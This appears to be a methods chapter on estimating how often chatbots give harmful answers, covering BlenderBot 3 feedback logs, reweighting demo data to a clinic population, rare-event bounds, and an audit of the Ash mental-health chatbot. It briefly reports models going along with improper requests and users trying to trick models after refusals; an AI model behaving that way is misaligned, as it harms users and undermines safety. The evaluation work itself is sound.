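| Visitor's rating | Number of replies | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
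| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Disliked as off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

A like is weak evidence of quality because crowdworkers also approved of most unrated replies. Based on the samples, crowdworkers would consider about 460,000 unrated replies and about 29,000 disliked replies bad. A company that read only the disliked replies would miss more than nine in ten of the bad ones.

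Agreement between visitors and crowdworkers also depends on how researchers count the crowdworkers' votes. In the earlier data, from a smaller version of the bot, Shuster and colleagues counted a reply as disliked if any of three crowdworkers disliked it. Under that rule, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of visitors' likes and 79% of their dislikes. In the later data, with majority voting, they agreed with 90% of likes but only about half of dislikes.

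Praise from a user can be a sign that the model failed. Liu and colleagues found that messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both LMSYS and WildChat. When they read these messages, they saw users praising models for going along with improper requests. The size of the effect is uncertain because they used GPT-4o-mini to find the praise, and in their harder test it correctly told praise, complaints and other messages apart only 55% of the time.

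### Recalculating the rate for a different mix

If a log contains several groups of users, its overall failure rate is

$$r = \sum_g s_g\,r_g$$

where $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of the bot's messages and $r_g$ is the failure rate in that group. In the BlenderBot 3 data, 28.9% of the bot's messages were in adversarial conversations, which gives

$$0.711 \times 0.59\% + 0.289 \times 2.4\% \approx 1.1\%$$

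Adversarial conversations thus account for about 62% of the inappropriate replies. If Meta had expected only 2% of messages in a released product to be in such conversations, the same formula would have given

$$0.98 \times 0.59\% + 0.02 \times 2.4\% \approx 0.63\%$$

The shares and the rates have to use the same unit. These rates are per message, so the right share is 28.9% of messages, not 26% of conversations. The clinic's limit, however, is per conversation. A standard BlenderBot 3 conversation had about 12 bot replies, so a rate of 0.59% per reply means about 7 inappropriate replies per 100 conversations.

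The calculation also assumes that each group's failure rate stays the same when its share changes. That assumption would fail if, for example, the demo's standard users were mostly curious people and the product's were mostly patients.

### Whether the groups depended on the bot's failures

The first calculation matches the reported 1.1%, but it would do so however Xu and colleagues divided the conversations, as long as the shares and rates came from the same messages. The match is therefore no evidence that they divided the conversations correctly, and the 0.63% depends on that division.

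Ideally the groups would reflect only what visitors were trying to do. Xu and colleagues based them on the classifier's flags across the whole conversation, a split they call "relatively arbitrary". If flags on the bot's side counted, a single one was enough to make any conversation of fewer than 20 messages adversarial. A polite visitor might also have sworn at the bot after a rude reply and been flagged for it. In both cases the bot's failure would move the conversation out of the standard group. This problem, which statisticians call conditioning on the outcome, would make the standard group's failure rate look too low.

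Filtering out hostile sessions can greatly lower the measured rate of harmful answers. Suppose 1,000 patients use the medicines demo and 10 get a harmful answer. Six of the 10 swear at the assistant, and a filter marks their sessions as hostile. That leaves 4 harmful answers in 994 ordinary sessions, a rate of 0.4%, when the true rate is 1%.

BlenderBot 3's design somewhat reduced the risk that its own inappropriate replies would put a conversation in the adversarial group. The classifier checked replies before visitors received them, so the inappropriate replies in the log were ones it had missed, and they probably didn't trigger flags. Flagged drafts and offended visitors could still have moved some conversations into that group.

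The classifier's mistakes could also raise the standard rate. Crowdworkers judged 4.8% of visitors' messages in standard conversations inappropriate, so some hostile use remained there. On a measure that combines the share of unsafe messages caught with the share of flags that were correct, the classifier scored 51 out of 100 on the demo data, compared with 80 to 94 on older datasets. The demo data was a hard test because the only unsafe bot replies in the log were those the classifier had let through.

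Xu and colleagues also tried stricter cut-offs, so readers can see how much the choice matters. The last column applies the mixture formula with 2% of messages in adversarial conversations.

| Flagged messages needed to call a conversation adversarial | Bot messages in adversarial conversations | Inappropriate replies, standard | Inappropriate replies, adversarial | Overall rate with a 2% adversarial share |
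| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 5% | 28.9% | 0.59% | 2.4% | 0.63% |
| More than 2% | 52.6% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.33% |
| More than 1% | 63.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.33% |

Changing an arbitrary cut-off roughly halves the predicted rate. The stricter cut-offs aren't clearly better, because they partly sort conversations by length. At 1%, one flag is enough for any conversation of fewer than 100 messages, and a long conversation has more chances to get one. At that cut-off, adversarial conversations average 31 messages and standard ones 16. It is also less plausible that a group defined so broadly would contain only 2% of a product's messages.

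The medicines company can avoid most of this problem by having people classify each session using only what the visitor typed before the answer that physicians are grading. According to Xu and colleagues, Meta's release of the BlenderBot data includes a version that keeps only conversations in which the human never triggered a safety classifier. That rule ignores flags on the bot's messages, but it still removes conversations in which visitors lost their temper after a bad reply.

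### Judging visitors by several messages

A single message often isn't enough to identify a hostile user. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to find "trolls" among honest "helpers". They took messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled as safe or unsafe, and assigned about ten to each simulated user. In the main experiment, half of the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on the resulting labels made errors on 31% of test messages, compared with 4% when all the users were helpers. Removing individual labels that looked wrong cut the error rate to 19%. Also removing every user with too many suspicious labels cut it to 12%, because trolls tend to mislabel messages repeatedly.

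Another of their methods scores each message as

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

where $f$ is how trustworthy the message looks by itself, $g$ is the average for the same user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Ju and colleagues tried this on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. It picked out the messages that crowdworkers considered poor better than a method that scored each message separately.

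None of the methods helped with trolls who wrote only subtly unsafe messages and always labelled them safe. The methods also removed a lot of good data. The one that reached a 12% error rate removed 83% of the messages it should have, but 46% of the messages it removed should have been kept.

Losing some good messages matters little for training a model but much more for a safety claim, because a patient in pain who swears, repeats a question and types in fragments can look like a troll. The medicines company should use such scores to decide which sessions people read first, not to delete sessions. Scoring also needs several messages from each visitor, and a demo without accounts may not be able to link them.

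### Failures that hostile visitors don't trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish adversarial users from benign users who trigger a harmful reply by accident. They think the same reply is probably worse when a benign user gets it, and note that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent. Microsoft's red team therefore also poses as people in distress, including someone who has lost a loved one and someone who says they intend to self-harm. The team relies on human experts to judge medical replies because it finds AI models less reliable judges in that field.

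Patients can trigger failures that hostile visitors have no reason to look for. Someone who wants to embarrass a company will try to make the model produce insults or forbidden instructions. A patient is more at risk from a plausible but wrong dose, which the model might give because the patient didn't know to mention their kidney disease or typed only half a question in a panic.

So a log full of attacks can overstate the failure rate in ordinary use, but deleting the attacks can make the estimate worse. The following invented figures describe the users of the medicines demo and the clinic.

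| Kind of visitor | Share of demo sessions | Share of clinic sessions | Sessions with a harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curious | 60% | 5% | 0.02% |
| Deliberate tester | 20% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Hostile | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Real need | 10% | 95% | 0.2% |

The demo's overall rate of harmful answers is 0.23%, and the clinic's would be 0.19%. If the company deletes the sessions from testers and hostile users, the demo's rate drops to 0.046%, just under the clinic's limit of 0.05% (1 in 2,000). The cleaned log looks safe because six in seven of the remaining sessions come from curious people asking easy questions. The clinic's rate would still be almost four times its limit.

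The testers' sessions are still useful because physicians can take each failure a tester found, rewrite the question as an ordinary patient might ask it, and run it on the clinic's version. To estimate the rate of harmful answers, the company should separately analyze sessions from visitors with a real need. A log of 20,000 sessions would include 2,000 of these, with about four harmful answers, which is too few for a precise estimate.

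## Reweighting demo results to the intended population

In the BlenderBot 3 example, changing the share of adversarial conversations changed the predicted failure rate. An analyst can do the same with age, health or any other feature that divides users into groups. The formula is the same, with the clinic's shares in place of the demo's:

$$r_{\text{clinic}} = \sum_g t_g\,r_g$$

where $t_g$ is group $g$'s share of the clinic's conversations and $r_g$ is still its failure rate in the demo.

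Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, call this kind of equation a transport formula. They imagine applying the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the analyst can take the effect at each age from Los Angeles and average the effects, weighted by New York's age distribution. Demographers have standardised figures this way for about a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim work out when the method is valid.

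For a demo, the formula gives the right answer under two conditions. Every kind of case at the clinic must also occur in the demo (overlap), and no unmeasured difference can affect the result, so that within each group the assistant fails equally often in the demo and at the clinic.

### An invented medicines assistant

All the figures in this example are invented. A medicines demo logs 20,000 sessions, and to keep things simple every visitor has a real question. Physicians grade all the sessions and record a failure if any answer is wrong or incomplete, even harmlessly. The company wants to claim that fewer than 2% of the clinic's conversations would contain a failure. (That is much looser than the earlier limit of 1 in 2,000, which was for harmful answers.)

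| Age group | Demo sessions | Failures | Failure rate | Share of demo | Share of clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 or under | 19,000 | 95 | 0.5% | 95% | 40% |
| Over 65 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 5% | 60% |

The demo's average failure rate is 115 out of 20,000, or 0.575%. For the clinic, the transport formula gives

$$0.4 \times 0.5\% + 0.6 \times 2\% = 1.4\%$$

which is more than twice as high, although the assistant is exactly the same.

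The shares and the rates have to use the same unit. If people over 65 made up 60% of the clinic's patients but held 75% of its conversations, the estimate would rise to about 1.6%.

### Inverse-odds weights

The formula is easy to apply by hand when age is the only feature. With age, language, kidney disease and the number of medicines, there are dozens of groups, and many contain only a few sessions. Analysts then usually weight each session instead, so that the kinds of sessions that are more common at the clinic than in the demo count for more.

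Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Transportability of Trial Results Using Inverse Odds of Sampling Weights*, derive weights for estimating what a trial's result would be in a different population. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, explain how to build these weights. For a demo, the steps would be as follows.

1. Put the demo sessions and a sample of the clinic's conversations into one table, with a column for the source.
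2. Fit a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts the source from the features.
3. Give each demo session the weight
$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{clinic} \mid x)}{P(\text{demo} \mid x)}$$
where $x$ stands for the session's features. This is the inverse of the odds that a row with those features came from the demo.
4. Take the weighted average of the demo's failures.

Suppose the clinic sample has 1,000 conversations, 600 of them with people over 65. The table holds 1,000 demo rows and 600 clinic rows for the older group, so each older demo session gets a weight of 600/1,000, or 0.6. Each younger one gets 400/19,000, or about 0.021. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so we can rescale them to average 1 across the demo sessions, which gives 12 and 0.42. The 20 older failures count as 240 and the 95 younger ones as 40. The total is 280 out of 20,000, which is again 1.4%.

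Epidemiologists developed these methods for clinical trials. Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, took a 1996 trial of HIV treatment with 1,156 patients and standardised its result to everyone in the United States who was infected with HIV in 2006. The estimated benefit was 12% smaller than in the trial. This estimate holds if they measured and correctly modelled every factor that affected both who entered the trial and how well the treatment worked. Ling, Jreich and colleagues (2022), in *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest*, applied similar weights to a comparison of cancer drugs in ordinary medical records. These records are closer to a demo log because nobody had assigned the patients to a drug at random.

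A failure rate from a demo is in one respect harder to transport than a treatment effect from a trial, because a demo has no comparison group. A trial compares two groups, so anything that raises the risk by the same amount in both cancels out. Webster-Clark and colleagues note that an analyst transporting a risk difference needs to adjust only for features that change that difference and are more common in one population than in the other. For a demo's failure rate, the analyst has to adjust for everything that affects failures and differs between the demo and the clinic.

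### How weighting reduces precision

Giving some sessions much more weight than others makes an estimate less precise. A common way to measure the loss is the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. The statistician Leslie Kish's approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of session $i$. For the medicines demo this gives about 2,700, so weighting has cost the company roughly 86% of its 20,000 sessions.

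The estimate of 2,700 is a little too high because Kish's formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in all groups. Failures are more common among the older visitors, whose sessions carry most of the weight. Calculating the error group by group gives the precision of about 1,900 random sessions and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 1.9%, just inside the company's limit. The unweighted log gave a much narrower interval, 0.47% to 0.68%, but around a failure rate that is wrong for this clinic.

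Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 failures in the older group. Another 1,000 sessions from people over 65 would narrow the interval by almost 30%, while ten times as many younger visitors would hardly change it. A company with a limited budget should therefore advertise its demo to people over 65.

### Patients who never used the demo

Weights can't make up for a missing group, such as the Spanish speakers in the earlier profile, but the analyst can still put bounds on the overall rate. Suppose 20% of the clinic's conversations would come from frail patients who take many drugs, and that no such person used the demo. Suppose also that the age split in the table describes the other 80%. If the failure rate among the frail patients is $u$, the overall rate is

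$$0.8 \times 1.4\% + 0.2\,u$$

The demo provides no information about $u$, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall rate therefore lies somewhere between about 1.1% and 21%, before allowing for sampling error. A model can predict $u$ from the sessions of healthier people, but the prediction rests on the model's assumptions rather than on any frail patient's session.

Overlap has to hold in only one direction. Every patient at the clinic needs a counterpart in the demo, but the demo can include people the clinic will never treat, such as teenagers, because they get a weight of zero.

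A single counterpart isn't much use, though. If one frail patient had tried the demo, that session would carry a fifth of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about 25 by Kish's formula. The estimate would depend mostly on whether the assistant answered that one person correctly. An analyst should look at the largest weights before reading the result.

Adjusting for more features makes overlap harder to achieve. Webster-Clark and colleagues tried to transport the results of a chemotherapy trial to 46,739 women diagnosed with breast cancer between 2018 and 2022. The trial had 3,871 patients and recruited from 2002 to 2010. The two groups differed so much in age and in HER2 status, which affects treatment, that the weights couldn't balance all the other features. For some features, the weighted trial's value fell outside the range between the values for the unweighted trial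 and the target population.

They also had to make the two datasets comparable. HER2 status was unknown for 53% of the trial patients but only 10% of the women in the registry, so they merged "negative" with "unknown". Merging "no clue to age" with "65 or under" in a demo log would make some of the weights wrong.

### Reweighting on the wrong feature

In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, correctly calculated weights can still give the wrong result. The researchers haven't recorded age in either city, so they use language skills as a stand-in. Skills don't affect the treatment, but they tend to go with age. The result needs adjusting if New Yorkers differ in skills because they are older, but adjusting for skills would introduce an error if the ages are the same and New Yorkers just learn languages earlier. The recorded data can look identical in both situations, so the analyst has to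 know why the populations differ.

The number of medicines in a question could be a stand-in of this kind if the people who mention several are mostly ill patients at the clinic but mostly pharmacists in the demo. Reweighting would then raise the pharmacists' share in the demo to match the ill patients' share at the clinic. The result would look adjusted for the clinic's population, but it would describe how well the assistant answers pharmacists.

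Matching on more features helps only if they include the relevant ones. Suh and Chang found that a classifier could still tell chat datasets apart after they were matched on topic, task and length, so an analyst should expect some unmeasured difference to remain.

### Why a larger log doesn't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact expression for the error of an average from a self-selected sample. Let $R$ be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let $f$ be the share of the population in the data. The average of an outcome $Y$ among the people in the data differs from the population average by $\text{Cov}(R, Y)/f$. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

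$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_Y$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the data, $N$ is the size of the population, $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcome and being in the data.

Random sampling keeps $\rho$ close to zero, typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$, which cancels the effect of a large population on the error. Self-selection does not guarantee such a small $\rho$. If $\rho$ and the sample size stay fixed while the population grows, the error grows roughly with the square root of $N$.

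Meng applied this to a survey about the 2016 US presidential election. Because supporting Trump and answering the survey had a correlation of about −0.005, an estimate from 2.3 million responses, about 1% of eligible voters, was only as accurate as one from a simple random sample of about 400 people. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) restates the example in terms of response rates, with Trump's supporters 0.1 percentage points less likely to answer.

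A gap of 0.001 in response rates is relatively large when only about 1% of the population answered. It means that roughly 0.95% of Trump's supporters responded, compared with 1.05% of everyone else, so his supporters were about a tenth less likely to answer. In an evenly divided electorate, that would lower his share in the survey from 50% to 47.5%. This makes the example more worrying for demos, where one group may easily be half as likely to take part as another.

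Meng's identity also applies only when the people in the data belong to the target population. If none of the clinic's patients visited the demo, the company is in a worse position than a pollster, whose respondents do belong to the population being studied.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a paradox. In *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), Andrew Gelman objects that bias persists in a larger sample but doesn't grow. Meng replies that the error bar is misleading because it keeps shrinking around a wrong answer. The medicines demo illustrates both points. With 200 sessions and one failure, the 95% interval would run from almost zero to about 2.8% and include the clinic's rate of 1.4%. With 20,000 sessions, the bias is about the same, but the interval stops at 0.68% and so excludes the clinic's rate.

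### Vaccine surveys that missed and an Xbox poll that didn't

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a covid vaccine with official counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC counts were a good approximation to the true answer, and demo analysts rarely have an equivalent.

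| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a week | Much smaller |

The Delphi-Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Bradley and colleagues calculate that a survey of 250,000 people can be no more accurate than a simple random sample of 10. A random sample of 10 typically misses a figure near 50% by about 16 points, which is close to Delphi-Facebook's 17-point error.

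The CDC's counts weren't perfect either, but Bradley and colleagues find that Delphi-Facebook was 14 to 20 points too high even if those counts were off by up to 5% in either direction. They also mention reports that the CDC had counted too many first doses, which would make the surveys' errors even larger.

The two biased surveys also got the trend wrong. According to Gelman's page, both showed uptake levelling off in late July 2021 while the CDC's figures kept rising. By late November the survey and CDC lines had met, but Meng calls the apparent improvement an illusion, because any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere. Similarly, if a company's demo and clinic have the same failure rate one month, the match may be a coincidence.

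The same thing happened in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys from May to September 2021, with medians of 25,000 and 2,700 responses. The larger survey overestimated vaccine uptake by an average of 37 percentage points, even after weighting. The smaller one overestimated it by an average of 14, so a smaller sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

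Self-selected samples can produce good estimates, though. For *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) ran a daily opt-in poll on the Xbox games console in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Respondents were mostly young men, but after adjustment the estimates were in line with those of leading forecasters, who had combined hundreds of conventional polls.

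The team used multilevel regression and poststratification. A statistical model estimates each candidate's support in every small group of voters, such as young women with degrees in Ohio, using data from similar groups when one has few respondents. The analyst then applies the transport formula by averaging these estimates, weighted by each group's share of the electorate.

The vaccine surveys also used weights, so reweighting alone doesn't explain why the Xbox poll succeeded. Delphi-Facebook adjusted for age and gender, and Household Pulse for education and race as well. The Xbox poll also adjusted for party loyalty, which is closely related both to how people vote and to whether they feel like answering a poll that week. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the apparent movement in the Xbox poll came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded.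 Adjusting for demographics alone left that movement in, and adjusting for party removed much of it. *Forecasting with non-representative polls* recommends "aggressive" adjustment for both demographics and party.

The vaccine surveys probably lacked an equally good measure of whatever made vaccinated people more willing to respond. That may have been trust in official institutions, which is hard to ask about and has no census total to match. Axios-Ipsos did better mainly because Ipsos invites people at randomly chosen postal addresses to join its panel and provides internet access to those who have none. The survey therefore depended less on adjustment afterwards.

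Reweighting a medicines demo requires a variable that does what party loyalty does in election polling. It has to be related both to visiting the demo and to getting a bad answer, and its distribution at the clinic has to be known. The number of medicines a person takes is a good candidate, and kidney function may be another. The company could add both to the question it asks before the first message. Election pollsters find out within weeks whether their adjustment worked, but a company that reweights a demo may not find out until patients have used the product.

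### Visitors who come back

The calculations so far have treated the 20,000 sessions as independent. But if one visitor asks the same question 30 times and gets the same wrong answer, the 30 failures in the log are not independent.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, shows how much this can matter. The study examined whether people stop talking to a chatbot after it refuses a request, using the fact that a model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. It covered 29,936 WildChat conversations with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, all with some sign of risky content in the first message. In these conversations, a refusal seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to send another message.

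The 95% interval is −5.9 to 22.2 points after allowing for users who had several conversations. The 29,936 conversations came from only 10,130 users, and 76% were from users with more than one conversation in the sample. Treating the conversations as independent would narrow the interval to 6.0 to 10.3 points, which excludes zero, but the adjusted standard error is 6.55 times as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent conversations, this estimate is only about as precise as one from 700 independent conversations.

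Many of these users persisted after a refusal, often by repeating the request, trying to trick the model or sending an empty message to get a new reply. When Kireyev compared refused conversations only with those of other users, the effect fell to 1.9 points and the interval included zero.

The number of repeat users isn't enough to predict the size of the problem. In a set of conversations with GPT-4.1 mini, 96% came from repeat users, yet clustering barely widened the interval. What matters is how similar one person's results are to each other, and whether a few people account for much of the estimate. If each visitor has $m$ sessions, and $\kappa$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions by the same person, the variance grows by a factor of

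$$1 + (m-1)\,\kappa$$

Suppose the 1,000 older sessions in the medicines demo came from 100 people with 10 sessions each, and $\kappa$ is 0.2. The variance for that group is then 2.8 times as large. The interval for the clinic widens from 0.9–1.9% to about 0.5–2.3%, and the company can no longer claim a rate below 2% with 95% confidence.

Real visitors don't all have the same number of sessions, so a bootstrap is better. The analyst draws visitors at random with replacement, keeps all of each visitor's sessions, recomputes the weighted rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the interval. The bootstrap requires a way to recognise returning visitors. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so Kireyev could only group conversations with nearly identical prompts, which misses anyone who returns with a different question.

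### How large a hidden difference would overturn the claim

Analysts can't use the log alone to test the condition that no unmeasured difference affects the result, and many don't discuss it properly. *Use of transportability methods for real-world evidence generation* reviews six studies that transported medical results to new populations. Two discussed all the assumptions, and only one assessed how likely they were to hold and what would happen if they didn't.

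A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion. If we set aside the frail patients, the best estimate of the clinic's failure rate in the medicines demo example is 1.4%, and the limit is 2%. The claim therefore no longer holds if failures are at least 1.43 times as common among patients as among demo visitors of the same age.

To judge whether that is plausible, suppose the difference comes from a single hidden feature. A share $d$ of demo sessions and a share $c$ of clinic conversations have it, regardless of age, and the assistant fails $R$ times as often when it is present. The clinic's rate is then higher than the estimate by a factor of

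$$\frac{1 + c\,(R-1)}{1 + d\,(R-1)}$$

Setting this equal to 1.43 gives the value of $R$ at which the claim fails. The shares in the first two rows below come from the invented question profile given earlier, as a guide to how large such differences might be.

| Hidden feature | Share of demo | Share of clinic | Claim fails if the assistant errs this many times as often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
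| Kidney disease | 0.1% | 4% | 12 |
| Three or more medicines | 2% | 27% | 2.8 |
| Question typed in a panic | 10% | 20% | 8.5 |
| Name of a medicine left out | 40% | 50% | No value is enough |

A hidden feature can't raise the rate by a larger factor than the ratio of its two shares, so the last row is harmless here. The second row is the worrying one, because an assistant could easily make three times as many mistakes when considering several medicines at once. The company should measure that feature and include it in the weights.

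These thresholds start from the best estimate. To be 95% confident, the company has to start from the top of the interval, which is 1.9% even if every session came from a different person. A hidden difference that raised failures by only about 4% would then be enough to overturn the claim.

Sometimes the demo records a feature that the clinic doesn't, as might happen if the company asked visitors how much alcohol they drink. For trials, *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* presents methods for this. The simplest version for a demo is to put a range of plausible shares into the transport formula and see whether the answer ever exceeds the limit.

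Kireyev tested the refusal results with a related method, named after Paul Rosenbaum. He calculated how much a hidden influence would have to multiply the odds of a refusal, between otherwise matched conversations, to make each result statistically insignificant. For six of the 13 main estimates, it would have to more than triple the odds. Kireyev treats a result as suggestive at best if a factor below 1.5 would be enough.

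For the frail patients, the same reasoning turns an uninformative range into something the company can test. The overall rate stays below 2% as long as

$$0.8 \times 1.4\% + 0.2\,u < 2\%$$

which means that $u$ has to be below 4.4%, a little more than twice the failure rate among the demo's older visitors. More sessions from the general public won't settle whether it is. Physicians could instead grade the assistant's answers to questions from frail patients, with a nurse checking each answer before the patient acts on it.

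## Counting rare harms in a log

The reweighting example had 115 failures in 20,000 sessions, which was enough to count. Harmful answers should be much rarer. The clinic tolerates fewer than 1 per 2,000 conversations, and physicians who read a few thousand demo sessions may well find none. A count of zero limits how high the rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't mean that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

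Suppose that each session has a probability $p$ of containing a harmful answer, and that sessions are independent. The probability that $n$ sessions contain none is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any $p$ that would have given a clean log less than 5% of the time. The highest $p$ that survives solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so it is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Taking logarithms of the same equation gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

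$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the exact form is better.

| Cases without an event | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
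| 600 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.015% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the exact form and use it to plan small trials. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients took the drug with an added treatment and none lost hearing, the rate with that treatment would be below 31% with 90% confidence. This would show only that the combination is probably no worse for hearing than the drug alone, and Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless on such evidence.

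By the same rule, the 20,000 trouble-free sessions in the medicines company's letter would put the rate of harmful answers below about 1 in 6,700, well within the clinic's limit. That holds only if the sessions resemble the clinic's, someone competent checked every answer, and the sessions are independent, which repeat visitors make less likely. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads that a drug had "no serious adverse effects" ask similar questions about how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

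### The price of ruling out a rare harm

By the same rule, a claim that the harm rate is at most $p$ needs about $3/p$ cases with no failures. A limit of 1 in 2,000 needs 6,000 cases, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000. If there is a single failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 47,000 cases.

A session counts only if the harm could have occurred in it. If the harm can occur only when someone asks about a particular condition, and 1% of sessions are about that condition, then it takes 3 million sessions to collect 30,000 relevant ones. At 20,000 sessions every three months, the medicines demo would have to run for more than 37 years.

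The same arithmetic applies within groups, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety specialists use it that way. In the invented question profile, 400 demo sessions mention three or more medicines and 20 mention kidney disease. If physicians found no harmful answers, the bound would be 0.75% for the first group and 14% for the second. Both are far above the clinic's limit, although the bound for the whole log is far below it.

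A harm with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in 30,000 relevant conversations, and a clinic that deploys the AI will eventually have that many. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that an improbable event becomes almost certain when an AI model is used enough.

### An audit of 20,000 mental-health conversations

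*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The users had agreed to share their conversations for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund the research of a fifth. The conversations come from the deployed product, so the audit avoids the main weakness of a demo log, and the only remaining difficulty is that the harm is rare.

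Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot should offer crisis resources, such as a hotline number, when a user brings up suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A separate safety classifier monitors users' messages and shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. The audit counts a failure when a conversation contains such content and the user gets neither resources from the chatbot nor the banner.

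An AI model, the "judge", labelled every conversation four times. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations sampled at random | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flags needed, out of four runs | 1 | 3 | |
| Conversations that the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
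| Of these, also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the user ended the session with an ambiguous abbreviation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning resources, which the same user had received a week earlier and received again three days later. That user left positive feedback. The third case is a failure if the goal is to provide a phone number, but it may not be if the goal is to help. Stamatis and colleagues counted it as a failure, though they point out that a crisis script isn't the same as good care.

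### Three failures over five denominators

| Three failures as a share of | Number | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sampled conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations that the judge flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Those flagged in at least three of four runs | 482 | 0.62% |
| Estimated conversations with suicide or self-harm content | about 200 | about 1.5% |
| Confirmed conversations that the classifier had missed | 80 | 3.75% |

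The last rate is 250 times the first. The abstract gives 3 out of 800, but the methods section defines the main measure as the share of clinician-confirmed sessions that lacked crisis resources, which is 3 out of 80.

The 0.38% rate depends heavily on how often the judge raises false alarms. In September, the judge flagged 318 conversations only once or twice, and none of them was a failure. The team raised the threshold in December because the psychologists couldn't keep up. Applying the December threshold to both months leaves 482 flagged conversations and the same three failures, so the rate rises to 0.62% even though Ash's behavior hasn't changed.

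The 3.75% failure rate is probably too high for people at risk in general, because it covers only conversations that the classifier missed and leaves out users who saw the banner. The audit's best source for an estimate that includes those users is a separate random sample of 600 conversations, in which clinicians found suicide or self-harm content in six, or 1%. That suggests about 200 such conversations in the full 20,000, and a failure rate of about 1.5%. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two because it is based on only six cases.

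The audit also can't show whether Ash improved between September and December. If the three failures were distributed at random among the 80 confirmed conversations, there would be a 17% chance that all three occurred in September. Zero failures in December's 35 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%, which is higher than September's 6.7%.

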